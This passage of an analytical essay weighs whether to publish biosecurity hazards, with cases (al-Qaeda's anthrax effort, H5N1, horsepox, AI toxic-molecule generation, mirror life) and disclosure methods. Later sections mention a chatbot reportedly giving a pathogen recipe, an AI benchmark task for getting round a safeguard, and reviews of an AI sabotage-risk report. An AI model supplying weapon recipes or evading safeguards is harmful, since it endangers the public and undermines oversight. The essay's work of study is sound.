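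The files included a message of 15 April 1999 from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reprints much of it. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about such weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make. The two men started a programme the following month.

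This is unusually good evidence about what attracts an attacker's attention, because the man making the decision wrote it at the time, to a colleague he had no obvious reason to mislead. But it may overstate how much influence the warnings had. Bin Laden had already declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons. The warnings may have directed an existing ambition towards biology rather than created one. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in 1995, which could also be part of the explanation.

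Pita and Gunaratna think the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind may have come from William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Someone allegedly found a photograph of this in Afghanistan after the invasion. If this was the warning, it contained no method that an editor could have cut. Al-Zawahiri's message is therefore a good reason not to tell the public that biological weapons are easy to make, but it offers almost no evidence on whether scientists should withhold laboratory details.

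The book led al-Zawahiri to articles in leading scientific journals, and he asked Atif to find someone who could get them. But he also concluded that hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach, so he evidently didn't expect reading to be enough.

The programme's budget was only $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, the microbiologist whose field was food production, couldn't obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon his laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001.

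Nobody can say whether the programme would have failed if the war hadn't interrupted it. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than the intelligence agencies first thought. But there is no sign that al-Qaeda ever had a working biological weapon, which people who cite the message often leave out. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), written for people taking a biosecurity course, uses the message as its first example of how information hazards can cause harm, though the message documents only the group's decision to try to develop a weapon.

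A state may be able to do more with the same hint than al-Qaeda could. Lewis and colleagues mention that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons were useful. Japan then developed its own and used them in the Second World War. This is one interpretation of why Japan started, and it doesn't imply that countries shouldn't ban biological weapons. But Japan had the scientists and money that al-Qaeda lacked, so drawing its attention to the subject may have led to deaths.

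Together, the two cases give advocates of restraint fairly strong evidence that public alarm can attract people to biological weapons, but very little evidence that published science has helped anyone make one.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin had done related work. H5N1 kills many of the people who catch it but rarely spreads between people, and the experiments suggested that it could cause a pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

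The US government asked an independent panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both papers before publication. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and asked the journals to do this, though they were free to refuse, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The government also promised to set up a secure way to share the missing details with people who had a legitimate need for them.

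The board feared accidents as well as terrorism. According to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it thought that full publication would encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely. A record without attacks therefore addresses only part of the board's concern.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, who favoured publishing both papers in full. Butler called this unexpected in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. At the meeting, the scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, then revised their papers afterwards.

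The board met again at the end of March and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out the majority's reasons. The altered viruses no longer appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near future. Health officials might use the findings to watch for dangerous strains in nature. Other countries might also stop cooperating with the United States if it seemed to be hiding information that could protect them.

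The six dissenters, a third of the experts, had all the same details from the presentations and classified briefing, but they disagreed with the majority about what the paper would enable. They thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain, and that his paper could help someone misuse the research almost at once. They also doubted the benefits, because they thought flu monitoring was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread, and that too much attention to the laboratory's mutations might distract officials from more important ones in the wild.

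The majority changed its mind for reasons besides the science. The government had issued new rules for overseeing such research the day before the board's decision. In National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said the rules affected his view because his concern had always been what the next experiment would be. The board also noted that there was still no workable way to share sensitive findings with a limited group, partly because of legal problems. Without one, health officials abroad could get the details only if everyone else could too.

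Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, announced in April that full publication could go ahead, according to Medical Xpress (2012). The board had set the condition that Fouchier's paper include nothing further that would show how to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. In June, Science published the paper in a free issue devoted entirely to H5N1. The emptywheel blog post *Science Wins Out* (2012) called the board's fears "unfounded" as soon as the paper appeared, which was much too early to tell.

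No one is publicly known to have misused either paper. Scientists had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of research, and Lewis and colleagues report that most of it later resumed under new rules for vetting projects before funding them. They write that the arguments about publication are still largely unresolved.

The episode is weak evidence for openness. Fuller information made most of the board less worried, much as later tests made the new botulinum toxin look less alarming. But the benefits the board expected were still only predictions, and months of argument followed by a free special issue probably brought the papers far more readers than quiet publication would have.

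### The horsepox paper

In 2016 a Canadian team told a WHO committee that it had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox that is harmless to people. The work had taken six months and $100,000. The demonstration alarmed critics, but according to Berger (2024), one of the team's stated reasons for the work was to show that it could be done.

Even *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, which raised concerns about the disclosure, accepted that the experiment was physically harmless. The danger was that someone could apply the same approach to smallpox, which officially survives in only two guarded stocks. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* recounts that critics wrote to journals urging them not to publish. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS ONE published it in January 2018.

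American rules on dual-use research wouldn't have stopped the horsepox work. NTI pointed out that they didn't cover privately funded work or work done abroad, and that horsepox wasn't on the relevant list anyway. The authors and the journal had to decide whether to publish. The authors took legal advice and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) say that this advice guided the final version, but they don't say what it changed. A committee at the journal agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to a report in Science that NEWS.am reposted.

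Many outsiders doubted the benefits of the horsepox work. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but safe ones already existed. Gregory Koblentz, who later commented on Anthropic's cases, called the promised benefits "illusory" in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*. Tom Inglesby thought publication was a serious mistake that had left the world more vulnerable to smallpox. David Evans, who led the team, replied that the paper contained nothing his field didn't already know and that many other scientists could have done the same work.

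Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce also argued that the work takes advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. This is compatible with their other defence, since one concerns amateurs, who can't use the paper, and the other concerns experts, who don't need it. But people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to follow a published route but not to devise one, might still use it.

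Publishing a route early might matter even if others would have found it eventually. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that will become common knowledge in ten years. If someone publishes it today, the world faces the danger for 30 of the next 30 years instead of 20, which raises the risk from that design by half. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a biological catastrophe if the design accounts for 5% of it. That seems to be a slip, because half of 5% of the total is 2.5% of the total, not 2.5 percentage points. If the total risk were 10%, it would rise to 10.25%. That would still be a large increase from one publication, but Bakerlee and Alexanian themselves call the example contrived.

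Refusing to publish the horsepox paper in 2018 would also have come late. *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper* (Kupferschmidt, 2018) reports that the WHO committee had known the result for more than a year and that *Science* had covered it in July 2017. A journal could still have withheld the methods, but it was already public that the synthesis had worked and roughly what it had cost, which could encourage others to try.

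There is no public evidence that anyone has used the paper to make smallpox. The public response was mostly further argument, including a set of opinion pieces in PLOS Pathogens by four groups of authors with different views. Coyne's *Horsepox* introduced the set. One of the groups had written the original paper, and another contributor was the academic editor who had handled it at PLOS ONE.

Horsepox is a better case for restraint than bird flu because the benefits of the work were so doubtful. The case is still only moderate, since nobody can point to any harm. ContagionLive's *Synthesizing Biological Threats* reports that Koblentz himself thought the danger was more distant than in the bird flu experiments.

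### The program that looked for poisons

The next case involved AI, but it concerned chemical weapons, which can't spread from one victim to others. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for new drugs and screen out toxic ones. A Swiss conference on weapons threats asked the company how someone might misuse such software. The company's scientists had never seriously considered the question, so they tried misusing the software themselves. In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

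The researchers did not need approval from anyone outside the company to decide what to do next. The results made them uncomfortable, and they decided not to narrow down the list or make or test anything on it. They presented the work at the conference, published a short peer-reviewed commentary in 2022 and briefed the White House, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought they had stopped at the right point, because they had already shown that the threat was possible.

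They still worried, in the commentary, that a single hostile state or other actor could take what they had "vaguely described" and carry out the next step. Law in Action's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Produce Better Chemical Weapons* excerpts the commentary.

The critics mostly thought that the demonstration showed too little, not that it gave away too much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that things that look possible in theory have repeatedly proved impossible in practice. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. If an attacker's difficulty is making, handling and delivering an existing poison, a list of 40,000 more won't help much. But a new agent might escape controls and detectors designed for the old ones, so the list would still have some value to a capable state.

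No misuse of the work is publicly known, but its figure of 40,000 toxic molecules has continued to circulate. In September 2026, a Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review put it in a headline about AI producing biological weapons (MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026)). The introduction added that many scientists think current precautions are adequate, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily mistake an untested list of chemicals for a finding about germs.

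The case modestly supports announcing a danger while withholding the results that would help someone exploit it, since the commentary reached policymakers without the list. But the case is very weak evidence about attackers, because nobody knows whether the list would have helped one.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They feared that such bacteria could escape the defences of people, animals and plants, and asked other scientists not to create them. They published a long technical report on the danger at the same time. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life themselves.

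Like the drug company, the scientists made the decision themselves. They had less to withhold than the other authors, because nobody knew how to build a mirror bacterium and they thought it would take at least another decade. But they still had to decide whether to publicise the idea. Doing so might alert a hostile government to a weapon it had never considered, but if they kept quiet, well-meaning laboratories might carry on towards something catastrophic.

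Cohen's message, which caught al-Zawahiri's attention, had made anthrax sound cheap and simple. The 38 instead described something that the best laboratories in the world couldn't yet make and that might kill its makers along with everyone else. Few terrorists or governments would find that attractive, though some groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, don't reason like most others.

As far as anyone publicly knows, no mirror bacterium exists, so nobody can have released one. A government could have started a secret project because of the warning, and outsiders might not find out for decades. The case is a reasonable argument for warning early, while there is still time to stop the work and little for an attacker to copy, but it is not yet evidence that the warning was safe.

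### What the absence of an attack can show

The bird flu papers have been public for about 14 years, the horsepox paper for almost nine and the toxic-molecule paper for more than four. No known attack has been based on any of them, but that may not mean publishing them was safe.

Suppose that the chance of a related attack was 0.2% a year for each subject before publication, and that publishing either left it there or raised it to 1%. Someone who thinks these equally likely should ask how probable the quiet years are in each case:

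If publishing made no difference: 0.998^28 ≈ 95%

If publishing made an attack five times as likely: 0.99^28 ≈ 75%

The years without an attack are only slightly more probable if publishing had no effect, so they should reduce the person's belief in the fivefold increase from 50% to about 44%. Reducing it to 10% would take a total of about 270 such years across the papers. Yet if each attack killed 100,000 people, the increase would mean 800 more expected deaths a year for each subject. An effect can therefore be far too small to see in the record and still be a very good reason not to publish.

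The most alarming predictions, that terrorists would quickly exploit these papers, were probably wrong. If each publication had created a 10% yearly chance of an attack, there would have been only about a 5% chance of 28 years without one.

Even this calculation assumes that people would find out. An attempt that failed in someone's garage might leave no trace, and a state that learned something useful from a paper would keep it secret. The al-Zawahiri message is public only because a reporter whose laptop had broken bought two computers from a thief. Other groups may have read other warnings and drawn the same conclusion, or lost interest, and those that lost interest are especially unlikely to have written it down.

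There is also no comparison case, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have occurred if the 2012 bird flu papers had been shortened. Oversight tightened around the time the papers were published, so a decade without attacks could reflect stricter rules, harmless information, or both. If an attack did happen, investigators might find a famous paper on the attacker's computer but not learn whether the attack would have been possible without it.

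The well-known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are the ones in which scientists published and other people objected. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published. If those stories are true, the record is missing some of the best decisions to keep quiet and some of the worst, since nobody can tell what defenders might have learned from the lost results. By contrast, Bakerlee and Alexanian now list the bird flu, horsepox and toxic-molecule papers among the examples that beginners on their course can safely discuss, because those papers are already so well known.

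It is hard to judge whether a disclosure did more good than harm, even when it was meant to expose a weakness. In 2006, journalists showed that they could order fragments of a virus's DNA from a commercial supplier. Bakerlee and Alexanian, who generally advise caution, think revealing this was "probably" beneficial on balance, but say they aren't sure.

The known weapons programmes offer slightly more direct evidence than the quiet years do. Al-Qaeda had found relevant journal articles, and Aum Shinrikyo apparently had the protocols it needed. Both still failed, and a lack of published papers doesn't seem to have been the reason. That is a fair argument for openness about the science of the time, although two failures can't show what a more competent group would have done with the same material.

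That argument is weaker now. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that in the past, the people with a motive rarely had the expertise, and AI could narrow that gap. Al-Zawahiri thought he needed a specialist to use what he had read. Someone in his position today could ask an AI model to explain the same articles. How much that would help him depends on the model's safeguards and on how much of what he needed from a specialist was explanation. The safe years since 2012 can't settle that question, because for most of them a reader who didn't understand a paper had to find a person who did.

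## How to warn without giving the details

Someone who has a worrying result today can't wait decades to find out whether publishing it is safe. Besides publishing everything or staying silent, they can publish the result without the method, brief officials in private, give the details only to people who can act on them, or ask an outsider to check what the public can't see. Researchers and companies have tried all of these.

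### The Meselson Center's procedure

RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, needed a way to decide whether to publish its own potentially hazardous findings. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting procedure, which begins before the research starts.

The lead researcher fills in the first form while writing the proposal. It has ten questions and usually takes less than half an hour. She says whether the project is likely to uncover a new kind of information hazard, produce a new example of a known kind or make an existing hazard worse. If she answers "no", she can skip the follow-up questions. If she answers "yes" or "maybe", she describes the information, the harm it could do, who might exploit it and how severe the harm could be. She then explains how she would reduce the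 risk and share her findings. She also lists the benefits, including those unrelated to security, because Atanda and colleagues don't want the decision to rest on risk alone.

The centre's leaders read the form alongside the proposal. They can approve the project, require changes or stop it. If a hazard looks unusually new, severe or hard to judge, they can call in a review board with members from inside and outside RAND, but the board only advises them.

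The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team fills it in within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through, when it should have a better idea of what it will find. The researchers describe the hazard in more detail and score four questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). They also consider how well anyone could prevent misuse, notice it early or trace it to a culprit, though they may answer "I don't know". Before publication, the team fills in both forms again so that the leaders can spot hazards that nobody foresaw.

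The scores for likelihood and consequences then place the project on a five-by-five grid, which has four possible outcomes.

| Risk group | Recommended outcome |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Go ahead, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Go ahead, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
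| Critical | Don't do the research |

The best feature of this procedure is that it comes before the research. The disputes over bird flu and horsepox began after the scientists had finished the work and told other people about it. A researcher who knows from the start that she may not be able to publish a result can often design a safer study, for instance by testing people on a harmless exercise.

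The grid is its weakest part. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can receive the same score. For an event that would kill a million people, expected deaths are 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher. They recommend extra care, and perhaps a direct calculation, for unlikely but grave events. Pandemics are such events, so the grid is least precise for the risks that biosecurity researchers most need to assess.

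The people who make the final decision also work for the organisation that did the research. They may want credit for publishing it, or fear blame. Atanda and colleagues accept that self-regulation can fall short, and suggest that institutions publish anonymised summaries of their decisions, or at least the totals. Outsiders could then ask, for example, why an institution had reviewed 200 projects and never withheld anything.

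Their main historical example is also weaker than they make it sound. They write that al-Qaeda's anthrax programme was guided entirely by open scientific literature, but al-Zawahiri had concluded that he needed to hire a specialist.

### A worked case

The researcher who wrote to the minister can use this approach. Suppose she gave 100 beginners the AI agent and another 100 only a search engine, then asked them all to do a harmless exercise resembling one step in making a weapon. Of those with the agent, 34 succeeded, compared with 12 of those with the search engine. She has transcripts showing which advice made the difference. She also found that the screening software at some DNA companies had missed a harmless test order it should have flagged.

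She could practise tiered disclosure, which means giving different audiences different amounts of detail according to need and trust.

| Audience | What it has to decide | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether to take the danger seriously | The result, how uncertain it is and who checked it | The name of the step, the transcripts and the test order |
| Legislators | Which checks to fund and which tests to require | The same, plus the comparison with a search engine and the cost of each measure | The same |
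| DNA companies | How to repair their screening | The test order and what the software did with it | The agent's advice to the beginners |
| Evaluators at AI companies and testing institutes | Whether she is right, and whether other agents do the same | Her instructions, transcripts and scoring | The test order |

These audiences could act on her findings in several ways. Citizens could press for action. Legislators could fund checks on DNA orders and a second trial, and require companies to test agents before release. DNA companies could vet their customers more carefully and fix their software. Evaluators could verify her result, test other agents and find out whether the developer's new safeguards work.

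If she publishes only the figures and an independent reviewer's opinion of them, the first five of these can go ahead, but the last four require details. The public version therefore keeps five of the nine benefits, though perhaps less than half of their total importance, because repairing the software would close a real gap while a debate in parliament might not. If she also gives the right details to the companies and evaluators, all nine can go ahead. If she writes only that agents are becoming dangerous, probably none will, because the minister's adviser set aside a letter that said only that.

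Details shared in confidence can still leak. Suppose 30 people at DNA companies and ten evaluators need some of the details, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking what they know within a year. If all 40 receive the whole file, the chance that somebody leaks the transcripts is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. If only the ten evaluators receive the transcripts, the chance is about 5%. Atanda and colleagues quote one of their experts, who warned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with people who need it.

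She must also decide whether to name the AI agent. If it runs on the developer's computers, she can give the developer a few weeks to improve the safeguards and then publish the name. If people can download it, naming it would show attackers which agent to choose, but withholding the name would leave universities and companies unsure whether they were using it.

This case is fairly easy because nobody can learn how to do the exercise from a success rate. In the bird flu dispute, health officials wanted some of the same details that worried the security experts, so removing them would have done much more harm.

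### A box of test tubes and a missing prompt

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small box onto the White House grounds to brief officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe.

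A closed briefing lets officials ask awkward questions without putting the answers in print. The box was presumably more memorable than another set of slides. But within about a year the public heard the alarming part of the story, that a chatbot could provide a recipe, without learning whether a search engine could have done the same or whether a beginner could have used the answer. A RAND commentary nevertheless describes the briefing as a message about how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to making devastating weapons.

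Outsiders can't be sure who questioned the chatbot. Both of those accounts suggest that the chatbot gave Casagrande the recipe, but Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who had warned the Senate about pandemic agents, questioned ChatGPT and packed the tubes, and that a colleague took them to the meeting. If so, the demonstration showed what a genetic engineer could get from a chatbot, which is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do with one.

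Esvelt later shared some of his chatbot conversations with Dance's newspaper, The New York Times, and withheld others he thought too dangerous. He may have chosen well, but readers have to trust his judgement alone about how dangerous the conversations were and which ones to share.

A private briefing also depends on having someone there to receive and remember it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House removed all staff from its pandemic preparedness office and revived the office only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. A National Security Council unit for health security also closed. When officials who heard a private warning leave, their successors may not know about it, but they could still read a published one.

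Liu and colleagues were more open about ABC-Bench, their test comparing AI agents with biologists. They published the scores for all three tasks and the prompts for two, but withheld the prompt for getting round a safeguard, for safety reasons. They acknowledged that publishing such results could be an attention hazard, but judged that the benefits were greater because major AI companies already used the test to check models before release. They added that the tasks covered abilities already documented in public literature, and that they had focused on measuring what agents can do rather than giving anyone new help.

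The point about public literature doesn't fit the omitted task very well, because Liu and colleagues also say that no published method for it exists. This makes the omission more sensible but weakens one of their reasons for publishing.

Readers lost fairly little through the omission. Anyone can still repeat two of the three tests. For the third, an outsider can see how the agents scored and how often they refused, but can't judge whether the wording was fair to the agents or to the biologists.

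### When the most cautious reviewer decides

Removing details is harder when several people have to agree on which ones. Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, worked with Microsoft to test the software that screens DNA orders. They found that AI tools could redesign proteins enough for some screening systems to miss them. Before they published a report, several reviewers considered what was safe to include.

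James Diggans of Twist described the experience at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The reviewers' opinions varied widely with how much risk each person would accept. The team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied, which gave the most cautious reviewers an outsized influence. Nobody could settle the arguments by experiment, because that would have meant making the proteins to find out whether they were dangerous.

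When any one reviewer can have a detail removed, the team will tend to cut too much, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Suppose a draft contains 20 harmless details, and each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to any one of them. If a single objection is enough to remove a detail, the team will cut about eight on average. Requiring two objections would reduce that to fewer than two.

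But requiring more objections before removing a sentence also lets more dangerous material through. If each of five reviewers has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous detail, all five will miss it only about 0.2% of the time, but fewer than two will object about 3% of the time. For a detail that might help someone start a pandemic, the lower risk could be worth losing eight harmless sentences. For most other details it would not be, so a team should decide how bad the worst case is before it decides how many objections to require.

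Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and more formal norms about which ones are significant, so that reviewers would have to defend their objections. Another speaker at the workshop said agreement had come much more easily at EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins. The company had asked its outside experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. That instruction may explain why they agreed, but it could also have led them to overlook dangers that would take a few years to appear.

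### Restricting access to papers and data

The Microsoft-led team used tiered access for its most sensitive material. When *Science* published the study in October 2025, the team kept some data and code out of the paper and entrusted them to IBBIS, an international biosecurity non-profit. Researchers who want the material have to apply, explaining who they are and what they want it for, and the more hazardous parts have stricter conditions.

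One option is to publish the warning and share the dangerous details only with approved applicants. The American government couldn't find a workable way to share details like this during the bird flu dispute. Under this arrangement, screening companies can get what they need to repair their software, and other scientists can check the work. But somebody has to judge applicants well for as long as the details remain dangerous, and an applicant with good credentials could still pass them on.

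Jaime Yassif of NTI told the workshop that independent academics and small start-ups can't afford to run managed access systems, so governments will have to help. Other participants worried that scientists with few resources might struggle to prove that they deserve access. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted openness to remain the default. He pointed out that some developers of biological AI tools post their work online and never send it to a journal, so a journal's policy on restricted data won't affect them.

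The more than 100 researchers who called for limits on some pathogen data in February 2026 want to act before developers train models on it. Their proposal covers data that links a virus's genes to its behavior, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* explains. Some developers already voluntarily leave data about viruses out of their models, but other people can put it back if it is still online. Lukosiute, for example, needed only a weekend and a coding agent to do this.

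Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, argues for acting now because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do. The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose the right data to restrict, so the proposal calls for governments to review any restrictions regularly. Restricting first and reviewing later seems right, because a restriction is easier to undo than a release.

Restrictions also reduce what legitimate users can do. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences before training one of its models. The company says the model remained largely as useful, but became worse at some tasks that matter to virologists and vaccine developers. This loss affects everyone who uses the model, whereas scientists can apply for access to data that are restricted rather than removed from training.

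### How outsiders can trust evidence they can't see

All these methods give the public a claim but only part of the evidence for it. The minister's adviser needs some reason to believe that the withheld part supports the claim.

An outside reviewer can read the details that a public report leaves out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a useful precedent, although it concerns a different danger, that an AI model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements.

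METR judged that publishing any of the five withheld passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving public understanding, though it thought the company could have released part of one. Only one of the redactions was about public safety, and the other four protected intellectual property or other commercially sensitive information. METR reported that the hidden text had little influence on its conclusions. A biologist could review a withheld weapons test in the same way and tell readers whether the missing pages mattered.

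Reviewers are more convincing when they sometimes disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's safety case, on the risk of AI automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and that the published evidence was inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. Without METR's review, readers might have accepted the right conclusion for poor reasons and then trusted similar reasoning about a more dangerous model.

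Anthropic had a good deal of control over these early reviews. METR reviewed the sabotage report under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. After reviewing the draft, Anthropic had METR reword one minor criticism. Anthropic also revised its own report in response to METR's comments, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions of the report and directed readers to the review of the original, so anyone can see what Anthropic had first got wrong.

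Access has improved since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. Anthropic therefore gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

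Biology gets less independent review under Anthropic's system for outside evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, which helped produce several of the biology tests, is at the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. There may be good reasons for caution with biological findings, but a power to remove hazardous details would be enough for that. A power to block the whole review also lets a company hide an embarrassing conclusion.

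Other companies have taken similar steps. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. All of this is voluntary, and a company that chooses its reviewers can choose lenient ones. Even a power to call in outsiders helps only if somebody uses it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

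A government testing institute has some advantages over a private reviewer. Its staff can hold security clearances and compare a test result with what the intelligence services know about real groups. But a government may have reasons to exaggerate a threat or hide an inconvenient result, and people abroad have little reason to take its word. It may also fail to use the experts it has. According to an analysis cited by Atanda and colleagues, the NSABB, the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, was supposed to advise on difficult experiments whenever researchers needed it. But the government has rarely consulted the board, which has offered no such help since 2012.

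Experts who see all the details can still disagree, as the board's 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper showed. A reviewer should therefore publish any dissent along with the verdict, or the public will assume the panel was unanimous.

A researcher who measures many things can report only the most striking result. If she checks ten unrelated outcomes and none has really changed, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pre-registering the main measure, as Active Site did, guards against this. A researcher who can't publish her full plan could give it to a third party, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if she later changed a word.

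Companies could also register in advance what result would change their minds. METR complained that Anthropic's sabotage report made few predictions that a test could prove wrong, and thezvi has made a similar complaint about Anthropic's biological threshold. But pre-registration can't show that a test is good or that the researcher reported the outcome honestly. A company could also register five trials and publish only the reassuring one without being caught, unless the registry is public and somebody notices that four are missing.

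Publishing test scores without the questions is the easiest method. It keeps dangerous material private and keeps the questions out of the text that developers use to train new models, where they would make later scores meaningless. But a score of 80% means little by itself. Readers need to know how experts and beginners did, whether the experts could use their normal tools, and what the highest possible score was. A harmless sample question would help too, though a company could choose an unrepresentative one.

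These methods work better together because they fail in different ways. A registered plan limits what the researcher can do with her data, and a reviewer can confirm that she followed it. A reviewer can also deal with redactions briefly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, states in one sentence at the top that nothing withheld was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. A similar sentence from a qualified biologist would be much more informative to the minister's adviser than the researcher's own assurance, without giving an attacker any information.

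### What a speaker can responsibly say

Having arranged for an outsider to read her records, the researcher could publish something like this:

> In a trial of 200 beginners, 34 of the 100 who used an AI agent completed a harmless laboratory exercise, compared with 12 of the 100 who used a search engine. The true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The exercise resembles one part of making a biological weapon. Other serious obstacles remain, and the trial can't show how likely an attack is. Two biologists with no ties to the developer have read the full record and agree with these figures. The developer and the affected DNA companies have the details they need. Parliament should require developers to test agents in this way before release, and should pay for an independent repeat of this trial.

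A researcher should make only modest claims about the level of risk if her trial measured one obstacle to an attack and not the chance of one. If she wants to estimate that chance, she should give a range and explain how she got it, because a phrase such as "a real risk" could mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another.

She also says what kind of evidence she has. A trial with a comparison group deserves more weight than a demonstration like the box of test tubes, and a demonstration deserves more than an expert's hunch. All three can justify a warning, but people often report them in the same words. The limits of the evidence should appear next to the claim, because headline writers may otherwise drop them, as many did with Anthropic's September threat report.

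The two biologists should let her publish their names and any payment they received. If nobody has checked her work, she should say so, since readers will otherwise assume that somebody has. She should avoid calling a weapon easy or cheap to make, even to get a minister's attention, because her figures wouldn't support the claim and al-Zawahiri's message shows that terrorists might hear it too.

She bases her recommendations on her findings and addresses each one to someone who can carry it out. If a warning ends in general alarm, officials have nothing specific to act on, and no one else can check a year later whether they acted.

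## Have public warnings led to protection?

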